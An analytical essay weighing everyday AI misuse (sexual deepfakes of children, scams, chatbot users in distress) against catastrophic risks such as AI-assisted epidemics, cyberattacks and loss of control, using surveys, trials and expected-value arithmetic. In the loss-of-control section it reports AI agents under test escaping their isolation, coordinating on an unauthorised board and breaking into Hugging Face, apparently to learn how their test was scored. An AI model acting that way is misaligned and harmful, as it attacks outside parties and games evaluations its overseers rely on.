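Surveys are the best way to count victims because they also reach people who never reported the abuse. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, used nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 and their parents or caregivers in 11 countries. *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse,’ UNICEF warns* (UN News, 2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one in 25 children, or about one pupil in a typical school class.

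The true number could be higher or lower. Children who do not know that a fake exists cannot report it, and some who do know will be too ashamed to tell an interviewer. Others may say yes because they heard a rumour or misunderstood the question. Small errors matter when few children say yes. If one child in 100 said yes by mistake in a country where one in 25 said yes, a quarter of the yes answers would be wrong. Even after removing that many mistaken answers, the number of victims would still be very large.

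Far fewer children ask for help. In Britain, IWF and the children's helpline Childline run Report Remove, a service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken offline. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, already more than the 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

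| Source | What it counts | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised Grok images, scaled up from a sample | 3.0 million, including 23,000 of children | 11 days |
| IWF | AI-made abuse images that analysts identified | 6,310 | First half of 2026 |
| NCMEC | Reports with any link to generative AI | 1.5 million, or 0.4 million without Amazon | 2025 |
| Report Remove | Reports by British children of suspected fakes | 420 | First half of 2026 |
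| UNICEF | Children, estimated from surveys in 11 countries | At least 1.2 million | One year |

### The harm to victims, and why money measures it badly

These numbers don't measure how badly each victim was hurt. McGlynn and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Fontana and colleagues, drew on interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, meaning the making or sharing of sexual images without consent. Victims described harm well beyond immediate distress, including social rupture, isolation and a sense of threat to their whole existence.

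That research covers image-based abuse in general and predates the current tools, so it does not show whether an AI fake hurts victims as much as a real photograph. A victim can say that the picture is fake, but people who see it may not believe her or may not care. Avoiding nude photos also would not have protected her.

Victims also have trouble getting the images removed. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported intimate images on X. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but it quickly removed the same kind of images when the reports claimed copyright infringement.

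Economists' methods for putting a price on such harm all work badly here. Adding up the cost of therapy leaves out victims who never get any. Asking people what they would pay to avoid the abuse gives more weight to the rich and little to children, most of whom have no money of their own. The value of a statistical life covers only deaths, and few of these cases are fatal.

Any dollar total therefore depends almost entirely on the price the analyst picks per victim. At $1,000 for each of the 1.2 million children in UNICEF's figure, the harm would be $1.2 billion, close to the lowest estimate of American losses to AI-involved fraud. At $50,000 each, it would be $60 billion, close to Gallup's estimate for all American scams. No evidence here supports one price over the other. But leaving the harm out of the comparison for lack of a price would be worse, because that sets the price at zero.

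The number of fake images is a poor measure of harm, because a private fake that nobody else sees counts the same as one that circulates through a girl's school. The harm depends on who sees the picture, how long it stays available and whether the victim has to face those people the next day.

### When a tiny share is more than a million people

Very large numbers can also come from ordinary use of a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on distress among users of ChatGPT, which then had more than 800 million users a week. About 0.15% of them had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI called conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare", but the number of people is still very large:

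0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

Another 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Shares this small are hard to measure, because a detection system that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce 800,000 false alarms.

These 1.2 million people do not belong in a total for distributed misuse. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is usually looking for help or company and is not trying to harm anyone else. If the chatbot replies badly, the harm is closer to a malfunction or to Hoffmann's "integration harm" than to misuse.

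The signs also don't show that ChatGPT caused any harm. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal, and some will talk about it wherever they can. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life, but OpenAI's percentages don't measure how often anything like that happens. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot.

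The quality of replies still matters a great deal at this scale. If only 1% of those 1.2 million people got a reply that made things worse, that would be 12,000 people every week. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it measured the model's responses, not their effects on the people who read them.

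## How likely and how large are the catastrophic scenarios?

In a 2025 survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. Forecasters have given more explicit estimates for epidemics than for any other AI-enabled catastrophe, but estimates from well-informed people still differ by a factor of 100 or more. The estimates for cyber disaster and loss of control over AI are rougher.

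### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

The survey, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the year 2028. A risk of 0.3% a year amounts to a 3% chance over a decade, and 1.5% a year amounts to a 14% chance.

"Human-caused" is a broad term. In a later survey, the institute counted both attacks and accidental laboratory leaks, and many of either kind might not involve AI. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is therefore more informative about AI than the 0.3%.

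The experts gave the 1.5% figure for a world in which AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. But the experts' forecast for today's world may not be 1.5%, because someone who imagined AI passing the test in the 2030s may have pictured a system that was also much better at everything else.

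The institute also asked experts how much safeguards would help. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first is for AI companies to keep their most capable models' parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The second is a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI, but AI companies control only the first.

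### Righetti's chain of six estimates

A survey answer of 0.3% gives no clue to how the expert got there. Righetti breaks the risk from lone attackers and very small groups into six estimates and multiplies them:

1. How many people there are with a given level of training.
2. What share of them could make a virus in a laboratory.
3. What share of those would get past the practical obstacles without being caught.
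4. What share would try in a given year.
5. How likely an attack is to start an epidemic.
6. How many people would die if it did.

The first three estimates imply that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack today, and that 981,000 could in the scenario with more capable AI. Most of the increase comes from the second step. Among people with a science degree, for example, the share who could make a virus rises from 1% to 11%.

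Righetti puts the chance that an attack starts an epidemic at 20%, with or without AI. An epidemic risk of 0.15% a year therefore implies roughly a 0.75% chance of an attack each year, or one attack in about 130 years. The risk of 1.0% a year with AI implies about one attack in 20 years.

In the scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training and Righetti considers them less likely to try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience would try each year, compared with 0.03 in a million science graduates, or 0.06 in a million with AI. These rates are very hard to check because so few people have ever tried.

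Righetti's 90% ranges for the annual risk are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. Both estimates rest on many of the same guesses, so if one is too high, the other probably is too. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. The sevenfold increase is more reliable than either estimate, as long as AI really does make that many more people capable.

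Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year without the AI abilities and 0.6% with them. Like Righetti, they put expected deaths at about 2,000 a year at present. With AI, they put expected deaths at 8,000 a year, with a range of 550 to 250,000, compared with Righetti's 14,000.

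These central figures for expected deaths are medians, but expected harm is strictly an average, and the difference matters for any comparison with fraud. Multiplying several uncertain numbers usually produces a distribution with a long upper tail, in which the average is well above the median. If Righetti's range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths follows a lognormal distribution, the standard shape for such products, the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. But this average depends heavily on the most pessimistic combinations of guesses, which are also the least tested.

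Righetti's figures could be too low as a measure of all biological risk, because they leave out states, larger groups and attackers who work with AI to find new viruses. Adding the last group alone raises the median to 50,000 deaths a year. The figures could also be too high for the present, because they assume that AI has reached the specified abilities and that nobody has added safeguards in response.

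Righetti and the institute's experts arrived at similar numbers, but this is only mildly reassuring because Righetti drew on data from a forecasting survey and the institute helped to run the review. They also forecast different events, since Righetti counts only small-scale attackers but includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Sceptics had long complained that forecasts like these went beyond the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., December 2024) reviewed the published experiments and concluded that the AI models of the time did not pose an immediate biological risk. One early study had found that chatbots could help students plan an attack, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Studies with such a group found no statistically significant advantage for people using AI. Peppin and colleagues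 also pointed out that getting information is only an early step towards an attack, and that nobody had tested whether AI helped with the later steps.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large test of laboratory work, a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects biology. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for making a virus, with no teacher or written instructions.

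Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, and nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. At the top of that interval, about 17% of the AI group would succeed, ten percentage points more than the internet group. Righetti's scenario also assumes a ten-point increase, but for a harder job than the trial's tasks.

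Other results suggest a small benefit. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But participants with AI found it less useful as the weeks went by, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

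The trial is less reassuring about what beginners can do with the internet, since five of them succeeded in eight weeks without AI or a teacher. But a real attacker would have a harder time, because Active Site gave the participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody was trying to stop them.

### How the forecasters reacted

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result before it came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, although some of the difference may be due to chance because the groups of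 forecasters were small.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which the survey defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Thirty kept their estimate the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision is defensible even after a large surprise, because laboratory skill is only one of the things needed to cause such an outbreak, and newer models were already replacing the ones in the trial.

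The forecasters said their median estimate would be 0.7% a year if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of all participants succeeded. They did not expect results this high soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

Experts have therefore both underestimated and overestimated AI. In the institute's first survey, they predicted that AI would match virologists on a written test about five years later than it did. In the second, they predicted that it would help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. Both predictions could be checked within about a year, unlike a forecast of 0.3% a year.

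### What newer models change

AI now clearly helps beginners with written and computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Peppin and colleagues' finding that AI gave no significant advantage with planning and information is out of date, but their point about the later steps still stands.

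*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials with results ranging from no significant effect to the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly, because some come from written tests and others from laboratories. A fourfold improvement in answers does not mean that four times as many people could make a virus, let alone that there would be four times as many attacks.

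There are two possible explanations for why AI helped a lot with written tasks but little in the laboratory. Laboratory work may depend on practical skills that text cannot teach, in which case better models may not help much. Or the models of 2025 may have given bad advice.

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found good evidence for the second. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have got a planning step right, but many of them then used the wrong plan. Only 29 reached the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at that stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%, and practical skill may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. People who planned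 correctly may have been more careful in general, so the rate for everyone else could be lower.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, which is a reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, though correct advice helps only if beginners can follow it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, goes further and argues that inexperience offers little protection because the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

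AI companies run their own trials, which are newer but smaller. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on an experiment in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for making a virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. Plans written with the new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with its predecessor. The new model's plans were significantly better than those written with the internet alone, but none was complete. Only 12 people used the new model and six used the internet alone, and nobody tried the plans out.

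In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treated them, like some earlier models, as able to help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons. This was a precaution, because Anthropic could not say with confidence whether the models had reached this level. It judged that they could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic described the risk from known weapons that remained after its safeguards as "very low but not negligible" in April and "low, but still not negligible" in September. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own models, based partly on small panels of experts.

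A small trial in November, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), found less. Beginners had five hours to write a plan with either Reflection's new model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave material help. However, the result was not statistically significant, and a five-hour planning exercise cannot show what someone could do with months of help. Laboratory trials, which Reflection has started for more capable models, should be more informative.

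States and well-resourced groups may also be a greater concern than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that they gain less from AI relative to what they can already do, but that even a modest gain could matter more for them. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Their research may have been innocent, so the case does not prove that anyone was planning an attack, but it does show why a forecast limited to amateurs working alone covers only part of the risk.

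| Source | Event | Annual risk without the AI ability | Annual risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | Epidemic from a very small group of attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same as above | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
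| Parry and colleagues, all forecasters | Human-caused outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% if 5% of beginners succeed with AI | 0.7% if 25% do |

The central estimates with AI are all between 0.6% and 1.5% a year, but each assumes AI has abilities that it may not have. In the last survey, the middle half of the forecasters' original answers for the overall risk ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year, or from one such outbreak every 20,000 years to one every century.

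### Cyberattack

Researchers usually study cyber disasters by modelling a single scenario. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, or between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion depending on its severity. This indicates how large a disaster could be but not how much more likely AI makes one, and there is no before-and-after estimate like Righetti's for cyber disasters.

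There are plenty of real attacks, however. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. How much AI mattered is disputed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

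AI was clearly involved in the theft, but it may have caused anywhere from none to all of the $6.3 billion loss. Even so, this one theft cost about as much as the higher estimates of a year's losses from AI-involved fraud against Americans. The yearly total for AI-enabled crime can therefore depend on whether one big attack succeeds.

The disaster Lloyd's modelled would be about 550 times as costly as the Binance theft. To estimate its likelihood from the theft, an analyst has to assume how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. In many heavy-tailed distributions, an event *k* times as large is *k*^α times as rare, where α depends on the kind of event. If α is 0.5, a loss 550 times the size of the theft would be about 23 times as rare. If α is 1, it would be 550 times as rare, and if α is 2, about 300,000 times. An analyst can't estimate α from one theft, and even a long record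 of thefts would be little help in estimating the likelihood of losses far beyond the largest one in it.

The Binance theft moved money from one owner to another, whereas an attack on a payments system would stop people from buying and selling. Thieves generally need payments to keep working so that they can spend what they steal. A state at war might want to stop them, so the risk of a disaster depends more on the intentions of such states than on the skill of thieves.

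### Loss of control

Forecasts of loss of control vary even more and depend heavily on the question's wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

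*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) compared the forecasts of AI specialists and superforecasters. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The two groups discussed the evidence with each other for months but hardly changed their estimates. The specialists' estimates may be higher because they know more about AI, or because people who worry about AI are more likely to become specialists. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but on questions that resolved within a few years.

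Some estimates are much higher. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) mentions an AI researcher who put the chance that humanity is wiped out by 2030 at over 10%. The article's author, epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, did not know whether the estimate was accurate. One person's estimate with no published reasoning should carry little weight, but it shows how widely estimates vary.

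Even the low estimates are not negligible, because the possible harm is so large. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 30 million expected deaths over the rest of the century.

Anthropic avoids numerical probabilities when it assesses its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into separate claims, including that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely". This structure makes it easy to see which claim a critic rejects. But "very unlikely" could mean one in 20 or one in 10,000, and the expected harm from a catastrophe is 500 times greater at the first probability than at the second.

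In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

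The break-in showed that AI agents can get around the barriers between them, cooperate in large numbers and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, all of which had previously been theoretical. It did not show whether agents could or would cause a catastrophe. These agents were trying to get information about a test, and nothing suggests that they were trying to hurt people or gain lasting power. A catastrophe would also require them to do far more damage and to keep going after people noticed and tried to shut them down.

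How much the incident should change a forecast depends on how surprising it was. Suppose someone saw a 5% chance of AI eventually escaping human control with disastrous results. If a break-in like this is twice as likely in a world headed for that disaster as in one that is not, the estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If it is equally likely in both, because any developer that tests powerful agents will have such accidents, the estimate should not change.

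In its August report, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, the same kind of setting as the Hugging Face break-in. If such incidents become more frequent or harder to stop, that would be evidence that the early stages of a disaster are becoming more likely. Estimating the chance that an incident then grows into a disaster would still require judgement.

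## Which is larger when both are put on one scale?

Righetti's central estimate is that AI-assisted epidemics would do about 12 times as much expected harm each year as AI-involved scams do in the United States. But the ranking can reverse if the comparison includes sexual abuse and fraud in other countries, or if it accounts for safeguards against epidemics. Including human extinction makes the expected harm from catastrophe hundreds of times larger.

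### The basic comparison

Righetti values the 12,000 expected deaths that AI would add each year at about $100 billion, which gives a price for each death:

$100 billion ÷ 12,000 ≈ $8.3 million

The highest survey-based estimate of what Americans lose to AI-involved scams is about $8.2 billion a year. At the same price per death, that equals:

$8.2 billion ÷ $8.3 million ≈ 980 deaths a year

The epidemic risk is therefore about 12 times as large as the harm from the scams. The scams do more harm if AI adds fewer than 980 expected epidemic deaths, which is less than a twelfth of Righetti's estimate.

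An error that large is possible. The low ends of Righetti's 90% ranges are 146 deaths a year without the AI abilities and 1,200 with them. The difference is about 1,050, which is very close to break-even. The high ends are 35,000 and 305,000, a difference of 270,000, or about 275 times the harm from the scams. Subtracting the matching ends of two ranges is only a rough guide, but it suggests that American scams alone would match the epidemic risk only near the bottom of the range Righetti considers plausible. The reviewers' central estimates imply 6,000 extra deaths, valued at $50 billion, which is still six times the scam losses.

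The comparison doesn't depend much on the dollar value we assign to a death. With 12,000 extra deaths, the epidemic remains the larger harm unless we value each death at less than about $680,000.

### How other assumptions change the answer

The 12,000 deaths include only those caused by AI, but the $8.2 billion includes fraud losses that involved AI and might have happened anyway. If half of those losses would have happened without AI, the fraud figure falls to $4.1 billion, and the epidemic risk is 24 times as large as the fraud losses.

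Counting scam losses outside the United States has the opposite effect. The scam figure covers only that country, while an epidemic could kill people anywhere. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, so if AI scams take the same share of output everywhere, worldwide losses are about $33 billion and the gap shrinks to a factor of three. If losses were proportional to population instead, they would be around $200 billion, twice the epidemic figure. That is probably too high, since scammers can take less from people who have less, though a small loss also hurts a poor person more.

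Counting sexual abuse could close the rest of the gap. UNICEF's figure for 11 countries is 1.2 million children. At $50,000 per child, the higher of the two illustrative prices used earlier, sexual deepfakes add $60 billion to the $33 billion for worldwide fraud. That brings distributed misuse to $93 billion, almost level with the epidemic. At the lower price, $1,000, they add only $1.2 billion. Distributed misuse would equal the epidemic at about $56,000 per child. Many people would consider that a low price for serious abuse of a child, but some of these cases may have caused much less harm than others. The count also leaves out adults and all other countries.

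If fraud victims' distress is as bad as their loss of money, worldwide fraud counts as $66 billion of harm instead of $33 billion. Everyday misuse then totals $126 billion with the higher dollar value for sexual abuse. On these assumptions, everyday misuse does more expected harm than the epidemic.

The epidemic estimate also assumes that AI has certain abilities and that nobody has added safeguards. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected two safeguards to remove nine-tenths of the added risk. That would leave 1,200 extra deaths a year, valued at $10 billion, slightly more than American scam losses. If there is also only a one-in-five chance that current AI has the abilities in the scenario, the expected toll falls to 240 deaths, or $2 billion, and scam losses are four times as large.

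Which of these figures to use depends on the decision. A company considering removing its safeguards should look at the full risk, because that is what the safeguards hold back. If the safeguards already work and the company is choosing a project for its next team, the remaining risk is more relevant.

If the scenario is five years away, it should be compared with fraud in five years' time. If fraud grows by 25% a year, which is within the range of recent growth in losses reported to the FBI, it would rise from $8.2 billion to $25 billion over that period. The epidemic would then be larger than fraud by a factor of four instead of 12.

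### Other disasters and extinction

A lone attacker with a known virus is only one route to catastrophe. Righetti's higher estimate, which includes new viruses found with AI, is 50,000 deaths a year, 48,000 more than without AI. Valued in dollars, those additional deaths are a loss of $400 billion a year, about 49 times American scam losses.

Cyberattacks are harder to include without an estimate of how much AI changes their likelihood, but we can calculate a break-even point. Lloyd's modelled a cyberattack on a payments system that would cost $3.5 trillion. If AI raised the yearly chance of that attack by 0.23 percentage points, the extra expected cost would equal what Americans lose to AI-involved scams.

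Extinction has by far the largest effect. Superforecasters in the tournament that Karger and colleagues ran put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is equivalent to about 400,000 expected deaths a year for the rest of the century. Valued at $8.3 million each, those deaths amount to $3.3 trillion a year, 400 times the scam figure. The scams would do more harm only if the chance of extinction were below about one in 100,000.

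Two problems weaken this result. The forecast covers every way AI might cause extinction, including loss of control with no attacker, so the result does not compare one kind of misuse with another. The price per death also stops making sense at this scale. Economists derive it from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and multiplying it by eight billion people gives $67 quadrillion, more than 500 times what the world produces in a year. Still, cutting the $3.3 trillion by 99% to allow for both problems would leave $33 billion, four times the American scam losses.

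| Assumptions | Distributed misuse per year | Catastrophe per year | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI-involved scams and Righetti's central estimate | $8.2 billion | $100 billion | Catastrophe, 12 times |
| Half of the scam losses would have happened without AI | $4.1 billion | $100 billion | Catastrophe, 24 times |
| Central estimates of Righetti's reviewers | $8.2 billion | $50 billion | Catastrophe, 6 times |
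| Scams worldwide, in proportion to economic output | $33 billion | $100 billion | Catastrophe, 3 times |
| Scams worldwide, plus $50,000 for each child in UNICEF's figure | $93 billion | $100 billion | About equal |
| The same, with victims' distress counted as equal to the money lost | $126 billion | $100 billion | Misuse, 1.3 times |
| American scams, with two safeguards against epidemics | $8.2 billion | $10 billion | Catastrophe, 1.2 times |
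| The same, with a one-in-five chance that AI has the abilities | $8.2 billion | $2 billion | Misuse, 4 times |
| American scams and superforecasters' estimate for extinction | $8.2 billion | $3.3 trillion | Catastrophe, 400 times |

Disagreements like these are common in research on rare attacks. Righetti points to two earlier analyses of nuclear terrorism that used similar models but reached very different conclusions because they used different inputs.

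### Why the average is so much higher than the median

Righetti's inputs confirm that the central estimates of expected deaths are medians, not averages. Multiplying a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice the reported 14,000.

One very high value can make an average much higher than a median. Suppose an analyst considers five values for the expected deaths per year equally likely: 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. The median is 10,000, but the average is about 222,000, and nine-tenths of that average comes from the highest value. If the analyst raises the highest value to 2,000,000, the average almost doubles while the median stays the same.

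The earlier figure of nearly 60,000 deaths a year with the AI abilities comes from an exact formula for lognormal distributions:

average = median × e^(σ²/2)

In a lognormal distribution, the top of the 90% range divided by the bottom equals e^(3.29σ), where σ measures how spread out the possibilities are. Righetti's range with the AI abilities gives a σ of about 1.68, which implies an average of 58,000 deaths a year. The same method gives about 8,000 without the AI abilities. Unlike with medians, subtracting one average from the other gives the average increase, so AI would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, valued at more than $400 billion. The epidemic risk would then be about 50 times the American scam losses instead of 12 times.

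But with a σ of 1.68, about half of the expected harm comes from the most pessimistic 5% of possibilities. Two analysts could agree about the other 95% and still have estimates of expected harm that differ by a factor of two.

The comparison between everyday misuse and catastrophe can depend on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. In many heavy-tailed distributions, as with the cyberattacks discussed earlier, an event ten times as large is 10^α times as rare. If α is 1, disasters that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people do as much expected harm as those that kill between 100,000 and a million, and so on up to the size of the world's population. If α is 0.5, each of these bands does about three times as much expected harm as the one below it, so most of the harm comes from the largest disasters. If α is 2, each band does a tenth as much as the one below it, and an analyst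 can safely ignore the largest disasters.

Fraud losses have a long tail too, but Gallup's $68 billion total already uses the average loss, so it needs no similar correction. The total is also far less uncertain. The top of its confidence interval is 3.5 times the bottom, while the top of Righetti's range is about 250 times the bottom.

### Why a few quiet years are weak evidence

Nobody has yet used AI to cause an epidemic, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1.05% or 0.15%, Righetti's estimates with and without the AI abilities. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is about 90% under the higher estimate and 98.5% under the lower one. Ten such years should therefore reduce this person's confidence in the higher estimate only from 50% to 48%. Ruling out a 1% yearly risk with 95% confidence would take about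 300 years without an epidemic.

The average of a short record is also misleading. If an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people happens once a century on average, the expected harm is 25,000 deaths a year. But about nine in ten decades would have no such epidemic and average zero deaths a year, and the rest would average 250,000 or more.

Quiet years are stronger evidence against very high estimates. The top of Righetti's range for the scenario is about 13% a year, and at that rate the chance of a quiet decade is only 25%. Because the most pessimistic possibilities contribute so much to the average, a quiet decade would lower the average noticeably while barely changing the median. But only years after AI has the abilities in question count as evidence about the scenario.

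Researchers can learn faster by studying the steps that come before a disaster. A laboratory trial can show within months whether AI helps beginners, and police may find failed plots long before anyone succeeds. These steps are less useful for estimating how many people an epidemic would kill once it began, because there are so few engineered outbreaks to study.

### A published example: the benefits of science against engineered pandemics

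Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether speeding up science is good if it also lets more people engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy weighed small, routine gains in income and health for billions of people against the dangers of a period Clancy calls the "time of perils", which starts when new technology causes a sudden jump in the yearly risk of a biological disaster.

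The routine gains are very large. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no risk to civilisation, the benefits of science outweigh the dangers as long as they kill less than about 0.15% of the population each year. With about eight billion people alive, that is 12 million extra deaths a year, a thousand times Righetti's estimate for AI.

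The threshold is much lower for fraud, because Clancy was weighing pandemics against nearly everything science does for human welfare, and American scam losses are tiny in comparison. Pandemics would have to cause 12 million deaths a year to match the benefits of science, but only 980 a year to match the scam losses. A pandemic risk can therefore be far too small to justify slowing science and still be a better target for safety effort than fraud.

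Clancy took the risk itself from the same tournament as the extinction forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 4% chance by the end of 2100. The subject experts' medians were 1.22% and 10.25%. An event of that size would kill at least 80 million people, so even the superforecasters' 0.25%, spread over the roughly eight years it covered, comes to at least 25,000 expected deaths a year. That is twice what Righetti attributes to AI, but it includes attacks by states and many scenarios that don't involve AI.

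Clancy found that the possible end of civilisation changed the conclusion, but pandemics that civilisation survives did not, because the forecasts of additional deaths were well below the 0.15% threshold. By Clancy's estimates, the experts' forecasts implied a yearly death rate 20 times as high as the superforecasters' and a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high. With the experts' forecasts, one version of the model favours not speeding up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare, while with the superforecasters' it would have to be worth vastly more. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters but left readers to choose.

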